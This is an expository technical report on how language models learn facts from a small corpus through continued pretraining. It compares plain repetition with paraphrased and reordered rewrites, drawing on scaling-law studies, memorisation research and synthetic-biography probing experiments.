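# Repetition and paraphrase in teaching a language model facts from a small corpus

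## How a model learns from text, and how recall is tested

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to everything that could follow the words it is given. Developers build one by *pretraining*, which means running it over a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, and adjusting its internal numbers (its *weights*) to improve its predictions. The finished model can answer many questions about the world because the text contained the answers.

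People often want a model to know something that the web barely contains, such as an equipment manual, a set of case files or last month's research papers. If they continue training the model on those documents, the *source corpus*, and repeat them many times because there are few, it soon learns to reproduce the wording but gains little ability to answer questions about the content, and eventually gets worse. Training on *paraphrases*, rewrites that keep a document's facts but change its wording or sentence order, delays that decline and usually raises the number of correct answers, up to a limit. The question is why more passes over a small corpus improve recall so little, and what rewording changes. The evidence is mixed, with some experiments showing small gains from plain repetition and some showing no gain from paraphrases.

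### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a training text, it uses the tokens so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then compares these probabilities with the actual next token to compute a penalty, the *cross-entropy loss*. Jurafsky and Martin, in the textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (2026), show that this loss reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

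An imaginary manual contains the sentence "The Ostrand 12 press runs on castor oil," in which *castor* is a single token. After "The Ostrand 12 press runs on", a model with no training data about this press might give *mineral* a probability of 0.30 and *castor* only 0.02. The loss on *castor* is then −ln 0.02, about 3.91. After some training on the sentence, the model gives *castor* a probability of 0.80, and the loss falls to −ln 0.80, about 0.22. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. The training program averages the loss over all the tokens it has just processed and adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the average.

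During this training, the model always gets the true preceding words rather than its own output. The training therefore raises the probability of *castor* after "The Ostrand 12 press runs on". It doesn't directly train the model to answer "Which oil does the Ostrand 12 need?", so any improvement on that question is a by-product. The loss also gives every token equal weight. *Castor* is the informative word in the sentence, but *press* and *on* count just as much, and a model can lower its loss a good deal by learning the manual's style.

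The program adjusts the weights once per *batch*, a set of passages that it processes together, and the *learning rate* sets how large each adjustment is. An *epoch* is one full pass over the training text. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of 1,000 passages in batches of 50, for which an epoch is 20 adjustments. *Continued pretraining* gives an already trained model more of the same next-token training on new text.

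Trainers usually mix in *general data*, ordinary pretraining text, to keep the model from losing what it already knew. This makes epochs harder to interpret, because when the documents being taught fill a fixed share of each batch, a smaller set repeats sooner and the same number of training steps amounts to more epochs. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) gave 5% of the places in each batch to model-written documents about made-up events and the rest to web text. They also tried shares of 50% and 100%, and got word-for-word memorisation with no stage at which the model visibly generalised. It is often clearer to count *exposures*, the training steps in which the model sees a given fact in any wording. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) put their source documents into each of 100 consecutive batches, which makes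 100 exposures.

Experimenters test whether a model is learning anything beyond its training text by computing the *held-out loss*, which is the loss on text kept out of training. Some report it as *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the average loss. In the runs by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the loss on training documents fell towards zero, while the loss on held-out documents fell for a while and then rose. Once the held-out loss began to rise, the model was *overfitting*, meaning that more training improved its predictions on the training text and worsened them on unseen text. The usual remedy, which Google lists as *early stopping*, is to end training when the held-out loss starts to rise.

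### What "learned the fact" can mean

A model that has learned the sentence about the press might be able to do any of these things:

- Continue "The Ostrand 12 press runs on" with "castor oil". This is *memorisation*, the ability to reproduce training text word for word. Kirchenbauer and colleagues test it by giving the model the start of a training document and checking whether it produces the last 50 tokens exactly.
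- Answer "What should I fill the Ostrand 12 with?" This is *extraction*: giving a stored fact in answer to a question worded differently from the training text.
- Combine facts. Suppose another page of the manual warns that castor oil must stay above 5 °C. Someone asks whether the press's oil can spend January in an unheated shed. Neither sentence contains the answer, and the two together do.

A model that can recite a document may still be unable to answer questions about it, as experiments with invented biographies show most clearly. Models also often learn a document's facts without being able to reproduce its text.

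Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked these abilities together in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed pretraining OLMo, an open model with published intermediate states, and inserted passages about fictional subjects (one describes a government of Mars) into the batches. After every step they measured the probability of a target phrase in three kinds of sentence: one copied from the passage, one that paraphrased it, and one that combined information from several of its sentences. Each exposure raised all three probabilities almost immediately, most for the copied sentence and least for the combined one. The model then lost much of the gain before the next exposure. The paraphrase test was fairly easy, because the reworded sentence ended in the same phrase as the original and the model only had to complete it. Answering a user's question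 would be harder.

Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction using more realistic material, a set of 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. Their *factual probes* restate one sentence of the source, and their *inference probes* require the model to work out something not stated outright in the document.

### Common facts and rare ones

Pretraining teaches facts by this indirect method because it gives the model many chances to learn them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this by counting relevant documents in the pretraining text. For a trivia question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents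 and over 55% when there were around ten thousand.

The count is crude, because only a third of the matching documents the team sampled contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% had something relevant. Human annotators given the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. For stronger evidence, the team deleted the matching documents for a sample of questions, trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on what was left, and compared it with one trained on everything. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents, and both models did poorly on questions that had few to begin with.

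Ten thousand documents about Dante present the facts in many different wordings. As Lee and colleagues put it, "Knowledge is rarely represented once in a corpus"; an influential paper, for example, is followed by tutorials, blog posts and forum answers that each explain it differently. The count by Kandpal's team cannot separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their variety, because the two grow together in web text. In a small corpus, a fact may appear in only one wording, as when the manual gives the oil for the Ostrand 12 once. A trainer can increase the number of exposures by repeating the page, but varying the wording requires somebody to write new text.

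The success of continued pretraining in other projects is also little evidence that it works on a small corpus. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier projects that adapted models to medicine, law, mathematics or code, and the smallest used 14.9 billion tokens of new text. That is more than ten thousand times the size of the paper's own source corpus, 1.3 million tokens of articles and short books.

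*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and, separately, whether they could recall them. It counts a fact as *encoded* if the model usually supplies the answer when given the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. It counts a fact as *known* if the model can answer four separate questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. For Gemini 3 Pro, encoding fell only from 99.5% on the most-visited pages to 94.5% on the least-visited, while recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%.

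Part of the gap between storage and access comes from the definitions, since success in either of two tasks counts as encoding, while one failure out of four rules out knowledge. But the same definitions apply to every page, so they cannot explain why the gap widens for obscure ones. For large models, the older view that rare facts are never stored looks too simple, because many are stored but not recalled on request. It is less clear how far this applies to a private manual, because even an obscure Wikipedia page may have copies and retellings elsewhere on the web. The study also found evidence against a simple account of wording, with no significant difference between questions phrased close to the source and questions phrased naturally in any of 104 comparisons. The direction of the question mattered more. Models had more trouble with questions that reverse the order of the text, such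 as "Which press runs on castor oil?" when the text goes from press to oil.

### Four measures that can disagree

The most direct test of recall is *closed-book question answering*, in which the tester asks a question about the source corpus without supplying the text, then grades the reply. In this report, *factual recall* means success on this test. Grading used to require an exact string match, which marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a second model to compare the reply with a reference answer. On mathematics problems, even a small grader model agreed almost perfectly with rule-based checking. Scores also depend on whether the model may reason before it replies. In the Wikipedia study, reasoning let models designed for it recall 40–65% of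 the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

*Multiple choice* is easier to grade and easier to pass, since the model only has to pick the right answer from a short list. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among the options of existing tests without seeing the questions. On MMLU, a widely used exam in 57 subjects, it scored 39%, where guessing gives 25%. On a ten-option version, for which a model had written the extra wrong answers, it scored 41%, where guessing gives 10%. A model under test might not use the same cues in the options, so these figures do not prove that ordinary scores are inflated by that much. But they make an absolute score hard to interpret, so the change in score from before training to after is a safer measure.

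Even a gain in accuracy after training can overstate what a model has learned. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that training on documents about invented events raised multiple-choice accuracy on those events, and raised it nearly as much on other invented events left out of training. Some of the gain must have come from familiarity with the kind of text or from overlap between the stories. Without those other events as a control, all of it would have looked like learned facts.

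Models also learn to recognize a correct answer before they can recall it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. After each epoch, they asked the models both to state the answer and to judge whether a proposed answer was right. In every model family, judging improved first, and at some points it was well above chance while the models could state almost none of the answers. The training loss fell smoothly throughout this stage, with no visible change where it began or ended.

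The *log-probability of the answer* is finer-grained. The tester feeds in "The Ostrand 12 press runs on" and records the logarithm of the probability the model gives to *castor*. This measure shows progress long before the model's answer changes. If the probability of *castor* climbs from 0.001 to 0.05, its log-probability rises by 3.9, but a model that still gives *mineral* a probability of 0.30 will go on answering "mineral". The measure also favours training text that resembles the test sentence. Lee and colleagues resumed the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, using either the source documents or explanations of them written as textbook chapters, blog posts and questions with answers.

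| Training text | Log-probability of the answer | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (model as it was) | −16.30 | 34.3% |
| Source documents, repeated | −10.00 | 37.2% |
| Explanations only | −11.99 | 42.3% |

Repeating the source scores better than the explanations on log-probability, but on multiple choice repetition gains about three points and the explanations gain eight. The test sentences stay close to the source's wording, which probably accounts for much of the reversal.

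*Held-out loss* depends on what the experimenter holds out. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues held out other documents about the same events, the loss on them fell and then rose. It fell almost as much on documents about events that were new to the model, so a good part of the drop reflects style. Low loss on the training text is an even worse guide to recall. When the same team trained models on structured lists of the facts behind the documents, the loss on those lists fell almost to zero, but the lists improved answers to questions less than any of the other training sets did. The set of lists was small, so the model repeated it many times, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the list format from that of the repetition.

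## What a repeated token is worth

A trainer who runs out of text can repeat it. Researchers judge whether this is worthwhile by comparing how much repeated and fresh tokens lower the held-out loss. Most of the evidence comes from models trained from scratch on web text, because developers of large models also expect to run short of good text. The results don't transfer directly to a small set of manuals, but they show what repetition does and which conditions change its effect.

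### The effective-data formula

Until 2023, most developers trained large models for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against reusing text at all. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested that advice with about 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them trained for hundreds of epochs. They estimated each run's *effective data*, meaning the amount of fresh text that would have produced the same loss.

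Their starting assumption is that each pass over a text is worth a constant fraction of the pass before it. If the corpus has U unique tokens and the fraction is 1 − δ, the first pass is worth U, the next (1 − δ)U, the one after that (1 − δ)²U, and so on. When δ is small, a smoother formula approximates the sum closely:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here D′ is the effective data, R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one), and R\* is (1 − δ)/δ. The team fitted the formula to 182 of their runs and got R\* ≈ 15.4, so each pass was worth about 6% less than the last.

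| Epochs | Repeats (R) | Effective data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 U |
| 4 | 3 | 3.7 U |
| 16 | 15 | 10.6 U |
| 64 | 63 | 16.1 U |
| No limit | ∞ | 16.4 U |

By this formula, the fourth pass over a corpus is worth 85% as much as a pass over the same amount of new text, and the sixteenth is worth 39%. However long training continues, the loss never falls below what a single pass over new text 16.4 times the size of the corpus would give.

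The best-known measurement behind the formula compares two models of 8.7 billion parameters, one trained on 178 billion different tokens once and the other on 44 billion tokens four times. The repeating model's validation (held-out) loss did not rise during the four epochs and finished only 0.5% higher than the other model's. This result led other developers to adopt a rule of thumb that four epochs are safe.

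The rule is unreliable for a small source corpus. The smallest corpus in these experiments had 100 million tokens, about 77 times the 1.3 million in Yang and colleagues' source corpus, and the lowest loss on that corpus came at roughly 20 to 60 epochs. The models were also trained from scratch. After reading 100 million tokens once, such a model still has a lot of English to learn, so repeating the text teaches it grammar and common phrases as well as content. A model that has already read trillions of tokens knows the grammar, so repeating a manual probably gives it much less of this kind of gain.

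### Why the loss turns back up

Under the formula, the loss can level off but never rise, because each repeat adds some effective data and more effective data always lowers the predicted loss. In some of the team's own runs, however, the loss did rise. They trained a set of 2.8-billion-parameter models on 55 billion tokens each, using less unique text for the models trained for more epochs. The average score on 19 tests of general ability, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, was 20.9 after one epoch, 20.6 after four, 19.2 after fourteen and 14.1 after 44. The formula badly underestimated the loss of the 44-epoch models. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and excluded from their fit most of the runs in which the loss rose. They argued that a trainer can always stop before the loss rises, so a formula that predicts a plateau is enough in practice.

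In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and trained until more training hurt. With 200 million tokens of web text and a model of 300 million parameters, more epochs lowered the held-out loss at first and then raised it. Making the model bigger had the same effect. Even after they tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

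Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats without fitting a formula first. They trained models of each size on varying amounts of fresh text to get a curve of loss against data, then used the curve to find how much fresh text would give the same loss as each repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Over eight epochs, the average value of a repeat fell to about 0.65 of a fresh token when the model processed 300 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and to zero or below when it processed 5. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a comparison ended with a higher loss than a model trained on the same text once. No formula that converts repeats into extra data can reproduce that result, since it would have to give the repeats a negative value.

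Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore gave repetition a cost of its own. They started from the Chinchilla law, an earlier formula for single-pass training, and added one term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·(N/U)

L is the held-out loss and N the number of parameters. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, the A term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the B term is the extra loss from too little text. In the B term, a repeated token counts as much as a fresh one. The last term is the overfitting penalty, which grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, and P sets its size. The team fitted this formula to models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs.

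The table applies the law to one combination in their grid, 250 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, using their fitted constants (P = 0.023). The last column uses the effective-data formula, which they refitted to the same runs.

| Epochs | Cost of too little text | Overfitting penalty | Predicted loss | Predicted loss, effective-data formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | 0 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
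| 4 | 1.05 | 0.17 | 3.71 | 3.60 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 3.68 | 3.40 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 3.94 | 3.29 |

Each further epoch reduces the extra loss from having too little text, but by less each time, while the penalty for repetition keeps growing. The two effects balance somewhere between four and eight epochs. Among runs with more than one epoch, the law with the penalty accounted for 95% of the variation in loss, and the effective-data formula for 58%. A longer version with four fitted constants reached 99%. Its penalty grows as R to the power 1.7, so each further epoch adds more to the penalty than the one before. A formula with the penalty also fitted Muennighoff's published runs better than Muennighoff's own formula did.

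The refit also changed R\*. It was 7.8 on the new runs, half the original value, and 14 when the team trained with a setting that discourages overfitting. So R\* depends on the training recipe as well as the text, and the limit of 16.4 passes is not a general property of language models.

A larger model trained on the same text tolerates fewer repeats because it has more parameters per unique token (a higher N/U). Chai and Xiong gave eight models the same billion unique tokens and found that the best number of epochs fell from 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about 4 for one of 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed near 4 at every size.

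Teaching a manual to an existing model is an extreme case. A model with 7 billion parameters and a corpus of 1.3 million tokens has about 5,400 parameters per unique token, against 2.5 in the table. The law would then give a penalty of 124 for a single repeat, which is absurd because a model guessing at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.4. The law describes models trained only on the repeated text, whereas an existing model starts with weights shaped by other text, and its trainer usually mixes in general data. The direction of the effect should carry over (a big model on a tiny corpus overfits early), but the fitted numbers can't be used to predict how early.

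### Weight decay

The setting that raised R\* to 14 was *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. A weight stays large only if the training text keeps reinforcing it. Lovelace and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0002. If the rate stayed there, a weight that nothing reinforced would shrink by 18% over 10,000 updates at the standard weight decay of 0.1, and by 86% at 1.0. Heavy decay makes it harder for the model to fit the quirks of particular passages, which don't help it on new text.

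Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, but models trained on their text only once did worse with the heavier setting at every compute budget. With 250 million unique tokens, the heavier setting did better than the standard one only when training used more than about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At three times that budget, perplexity was 20.3 with the heavier setting and 23.1 with the standard one.

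Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay was higher still for large models trained on little text. With 200 million tokens it was 0.8 for a model of 150 million parameters, 1.6 for one of 300 million, and 3.2 for the two largest, about thirty times the usual value. With these settings the loss kept falling as the models grew, instead of turning upward as before. The best number of epochs was still only 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones, so weight decay delays overfitting but does not prevent it. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar gain on 100 million tokens, where tuning weight decay along with the learning rate and number of epochs cut the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42.

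All of these models started from random weights, though Kim's team also tried continued pretraining on mathematical text. They found that 4 billion tokens could work as well as 73 billion when they repeated the smaller set over several epochs, trained several copies of the model separately, and averaged the copies' predictions. But 4 billion tokens is about 3,000 times the size of the corpus that Yang's team used. Heavy weight decay also acts on every weight in an existing model, including the ones that hold what it learned before, so the best value for a model trained from scratch could be a poor choice for teaching an existing model a manual.

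Two other remedies change what the model sees on each pass without changing the wording. Xu and colleagues added a copy of each passage with randomly chosen tokens hidden and trained the model to predict the next token from what remained. Even with heavy weight decay, this lowered the loss further, by 0.006 for the smallest model and about 0.03 for the largest. They estimate that the gain equals having 1.3 times as much unique text. They think hiding tokens stops the model from relying on cues peculiar to one passage.

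Chai and Xiong varied how words were split into tokens, so that *castor* might be one token on one pass and two, *cas* and *tor*, on another. This raised the loss slightly after one epoch, by 0.021 bits per byte (a byte is about one character), but lowered it by 0.154 after 16 epochs. Because changing only the token boundaries helped once the model had read the text many times, there is some reason to expect more from deeper changes to the text.

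### When the repeats come

The same number of repeats can arrive back to back or far apart. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, argue that the interval decides how much a repeat teaches. They define a *memorisation window*, the stretch of training over which reusing a passage is still safe. It ends when the model has mostly forgotten the passage or when further training starts to hurt its results, whichever comes first. That gives three possibilities:

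- If the passage comes back before the window closes, the model still remembers it. The repeat teaches little and pushes the model towards overfitting.
- If it comes back as the memory fades, the repeat restores what the model was losing, and Zuo and colleagues expect the most benefit here.
- If it comes back much later, the model has to relearn part of it. This avoids overfitting, but whether it costs anything in final performance is an open question.

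Researchers measured forgetting by training a model of 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens without repeats, stopping at various points to compare its loss on text it had already read with its loss on unseen text. Loss was lower on the text it had read, but this advantage mostly disappeared after another 1 to 5 billion tokens. The forgetting curve had the same shape whether they stopped after 20 billion tokens or 500 billion.

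If that range holds even roughly for other models, a small corpus repeats too soon. A trainer who gives 1.3 million tokens of documents a 5% share of each batch, as Kirchenbauer's team did with their invented stories, repeats them every 26 million tokens. Stretching that interval to a billion tokens would take nearly 800 tokens of other text for every token of the documents.

The evidence that longer intervals help is less convincing than the measurement of forgetting. Zuo and colleagues took 0.8 billion tokens of worked mathematics, lengthened the cycle by mixing in web text, and tested the model on maths problems. Accuracy peaked after about 30 epochs with a cycle of 0.85 billion tokens, and after about 125 with 0.95 billion. Lengthening the cycle beyond 1.6 billion tokens made little difference. But a 12% longer cycle is unlikely to quadruple the useful number of epochs by itself. The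 share of web text also rose from 6% to 16%, which could account for much of the change. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, along with their use of a single small model and a single subject.

Chai and Xiong isolated the effect of repeat order more cleanly. They presented the same billion tokens the same number of times, either as successive full epochs or with each block repeated several times in a row before the next began. Repeating blocks in a row raised the held-out loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, or about 1.3 in the units of the table above if a token is four bytes long. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch changed it by less than 0.01. So a trainer should avoid back-to-back repeats, but otherwise the order seems to matter little.

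An older result from Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) supports this. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, they inserted a batch of new text into training and then went back to the usual data. Inserting the batch several times at once left the model remembering about one percentage point more of it in the long run. Spacing the insertions out instead changed the lasting level by about a tenth of a point, whatever the interval. They measured how much of the batch the model could still predict, while Chai and Xiong measured loss on other text, so the experiments don't conflict. Spacing seems to prevent damage to general ability more than it strengthens memory.

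Concentrating repeats on a few documents also harms the model. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 10% of the training tokens from a small repeated pool and the other 90% from fresh text, much as a trainer mixes manuals into general data. They kept the 10% share fixed and varied the pool's size, so a smaller pool meant more repeats. Held-out loss was worst at intermediate sizes. A model with 344 million parameters did worst with about 155 repeats of a 4.5-million-token pool, ending up no better than one trained on fresh text with two thirds of the computing. Large pools repeated a few times and tiny pools repeated thousands of times did less harm.

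A likely reason is that repeats of a large pool are still close to fresh text, while memorising a tiny pool takes up little of the model's capacity. A medium-sized pool is small enough to memorise but big enough that memorising it crowds out other learning. The team reproduced the same hump in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points, so it isn't specific to language models. Unfortunately, 4.5 million tokens is the size of a realistic collection of manuals. However, the experiment measured harm to the prediction of ordinary text and did not test what the model had learned from the pool.

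### Memorising without overfitting

A language model starts memorising its training text long before it overfits, and it can memorise a great deal while its held-out loss is still falling.

Tirumala and colleagues counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top guess given the true text before it. This is an easier test than reciting a passage, because the test supplies the correct text after each mistake and some tokens are easy to guess anyway. They trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on a corpus of about 103 million tokens, and measured how much of the training text each had memorised before its held-out perplexity first rose. The larger models had generally memorised more. Because this memorising happened before overfitting began, it suggests that memorising is not just a symptom of overfitting.

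They also found that models memorised nouns and numbers sooner than verbs and adjectives. In the sentence about the press, a model would tend to learn *Ostrand*, *12* and *castor* before *runs*. The team suspected that names and numbers help the model tell passages apart, and supported this by showing that models memorised faster when each passage began with a unique number. This is mildly encouraging for teaching facts, since the words that carry the facts are among the first the model learns to predict in their original context.

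Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced memorised passages back through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with saved intermediate states. They called a passage memorised if the finished model, given 32 tokens of it, produced the next 32 exactly. In the one-billion-parameter model, the loss on these passages diverged from the loss on comparable passages within the first 1% of training. Within 10,000 steps, the model's top guess was right for more than 80% of their tokens, nearly twice the rate for the comparison passages. Scores on tests of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time, so the model was memorising passages while it was still learning the language.

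The study also suggests why some passages need many repeats. Each time the model trains on other text, its weights shift in a way that may help or hurt its prediction of a given passage. For memorised passages with more than five copies in the training data, these updates mostly hurt, and later copies had to restore what the model was losing. Passages memorised from five copies or fewer were little affected. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison used simulated updates and only 32 passages of each kind. Unlike Tirumala and colleagues, the study found no sign that larger models memorise faster, but it also found that they forget less.

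Repetition can also make held-out loss worse with no obvious sign of memorising. Trainers often read a wide gap between training loss and held-out loss as overfitting. When Chai and Xiong repeated each block of text several times in a row, the gap nearly vanished while the held-out loss rose sharply. Presumably the model overfitted each block in turn, then forgot it when the next one came.

### What held-out loss leaves out

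In all these studies, the held-out text is more web text, which never mentions the Ostrand 12. Learning that the press runs on castor oil does almost nothing to a model's loss on unrelated web pages, while any general damage from repetition shows up there immediately. The scaling laws therefore measure how repetition affects prediction in general. That is a reasonable guide to general ability, and Kim and colleagues found that models with lower validation loss also did better on standard tests of science and common sense. But it is almost no guide to whether a model has learned a private fact that appears once in one manual.

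A model's loss can rise without its answers getting worse. If the probability of *castor* falls from 0.6 to 0.4, *castor* is still the top guess as long as no other word is above 0.4. In forgetting experiments by Tirumala and colleagues, the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly leveled off while perplexity on the same text kept climbing, so the model was losing confidence in its guesses without changing many more of them.

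The average loss can also hide a fact that the model has learned. Suppose a held-out passage of 50 tokens restates the fact about the oil in new words. If the loss on *castor* falls from 3.91 to 0.22 and the loss on each of the other 49 tokens rises by 0.1, the average loss on the passage rises even though the model has learned the fact. A falling average doesn't show that the model has learned the facts either, since much of the fall can come from learning the style, as it did for Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

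So early stopping makes sense if the aim is to protect general ability, but the epoch with the lowest held-out loss may not have the best factual recall.

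## Why a model can recite a text and still fail questions about it

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) gives the cleanest demonstration that a model can memorise facts without being able to answer questions about them. When a model correctly says where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may be drawing on a biography, or it may have read that very question and its answer on a website, and the web is too big to check. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by making up both the people and everything written about them.

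### One biography each

They invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program drew the attributes at random, except that the city of work is always the location of the employer's headquarters. It then wrote one biography per person, with one sentence per attribute in a fixed order, and picked each sentence from about 50 templates. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied Communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Her name appears only in the first sentence of her biography, and the other five begin with "She".

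The researchers trained a model of 124 million parameters from scratch on only these biographies. A biography has about 73 tokens, so the whole corpus has 7.3 million, and training went through it 540 times. They then *fine-tuned* the model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. The examples were six questions with answers about each person in half of the population, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" Finally, they tested the model on the same six questions about the other half, the test half. Those people's biographies had appeared in training as often as everyone else's, but no questions about them had. An answer counted only if it matched exactly.

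By the end of pretraining, the model could recite the biographies. Given the true text up to the start of an attribute, its top guess for the next token was right more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered almost every question about the people in the training half but almost none about those in the test half. A much larger model, with 682 million parameters or about 7,000 per person, also scored near zero on the test half after 1,350 passes over the corpus.

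Forgetting can't be the main cause of the failures. Fine-tuning can damage what a model already knows, so the model could have learned the facts properly and then lost them. The researchers tested this with *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them, and accuracy on the test half rose only slightly.

With LoRA, the smaller model correctly answered 9.7% of the questions about the test half, and most of that probably comes from two quirks of the data. It got 33% of birth dates right, apparently because the birth date always comes straight after the name, and this adds 5.5 points to the average over six questions. Answering "New York" to every question about the city of work would be right for 13.7% of people and add 2.3 points. If the model did no better than that on the city question, its accuracy on the other four attributes was about 3%.

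### Changing the wording and the order

Allen-Zhu and Li next changed the biographies but kept the model and training settings the same. Each row of the table gives a separate model's accuracy on the test half after fine-tuning.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
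| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Extra exposures don't explain the gains, because every run trained for the same number of steps. Training covered each of the five versions about 108 times, compared with 540 times for the original model's single version.

Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. Five arrangements of the same six sentences brought accuracy to 70%, while five rewordings in the standard order brought it to 41%. Using a single random order for each person lowered accuracy slightly, probably because each person still had only one text and the birth date no longer always followed the name. Adding French translations raised accuracy to about 40%.

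These biographies are much more uniform than real documents, so the team also had Llama, an open model, write more varied ones from the same facts, some of which include invented promotions and hobbies. With one such biography per person, accuracy on the test half was 10.0%, so the failure also occurs without the templates.

### Where the model keeps the employer

To find out why the changes matter so much, Allen-Zhu and Li looked inside the trained models. At each token, a model computes a list of numbers (768 in the last layer of the small model) and uses it to predict what comes next. A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to predict a fact from those numbers. The researchers froze the model, apart from a small adjustment to how it represents its input tokens, and trained probes at the six points in a biography where an attribute is about to begin. Each probe predicted one of the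 six attributes, sometimes one that the model had not yet reached.

If a probe can predict her employer, Meta, when the model has read only as far as "Anya Briar Forger was born on", the model connects Meta with her name. If the probe succeeds only once the model has read up to "She had a professional role at", the model may need all the text in between to recall her employer.

The table shows the employer probe's scores at successive points in biographies laid out like Anya's. Each score is an average over many people and counts only the employer's first token. Always guessing the most common first token would score 1.5%.

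| Point in the biography | One biography per person | The same, with the full name in every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the birth city | 1.2% | 53.1% |
| Just before the university | 1.3% | 52.5% |
| Just before the major | 2.4% | 55.5% |
| Just before the employer | 99.5% | 99.3% |

After a model trained on one version has read Anya's name, her birthday, Princeton and MIT, the probe still predicts *Meta* no better than chance. One sentence later, it is almost always right. The model has learned that this sequence of words leads to *Meta*, but not that Anya works there.

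Next-token training does not discourage this. The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities make about 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the date and city alone single out more than 99% of them. When the model has to predict *Meta*, it has several clues that work as well as the name, and it can reach a loss near zero by using any of them. The question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains the name and none of the other clues.

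With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was right 99.9% of the time at the first of the six points, before the model had read any attribute. Shuffling makes every clue except the name unreliable. For about 60% of people, the employer comes first in at least one of the five random orders, so the name is the only clue in that version. For the rest, the sentences before the employer change from one version to the next, and only the name always comes before it.

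Repeating the full name in every sentence works in a similar way, because it puts the name next to each fact. Repetition alone only got the probe to about 53%. Combined with five wordings in the standard order, it raised the score at the first point from 5.5% to 98.1%. This is useful when preparing a manual, since a page often names the machine once in its title and then calls it "it".

A probe this simple might miss facts that a model stores in a more complicated form, so the researchers also let it adjust parts of the frozen model. The scores hardly changed. They then ran a second kind of probe on a person's name alone, and its accuracy closely tracked how well each model answered questions after fine-tuning.

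Partial shuffling leaves some of the problem in place. In another set of biographies, the researchers always put the birth date before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the city of work, but shuffled the order of the three pairs. The probes predicted the second attribute of a pair much better once the model had read the first, so the model's recall of one fact still depended on another. Training on five versions of each biography reduced this effect but did not remove it.

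### Help from questions and from other people

Rewriting every document takes a lot of work, but Allen-Zhu and Li raised accuracy in two other experiments without changing the biographies of the people in the test.

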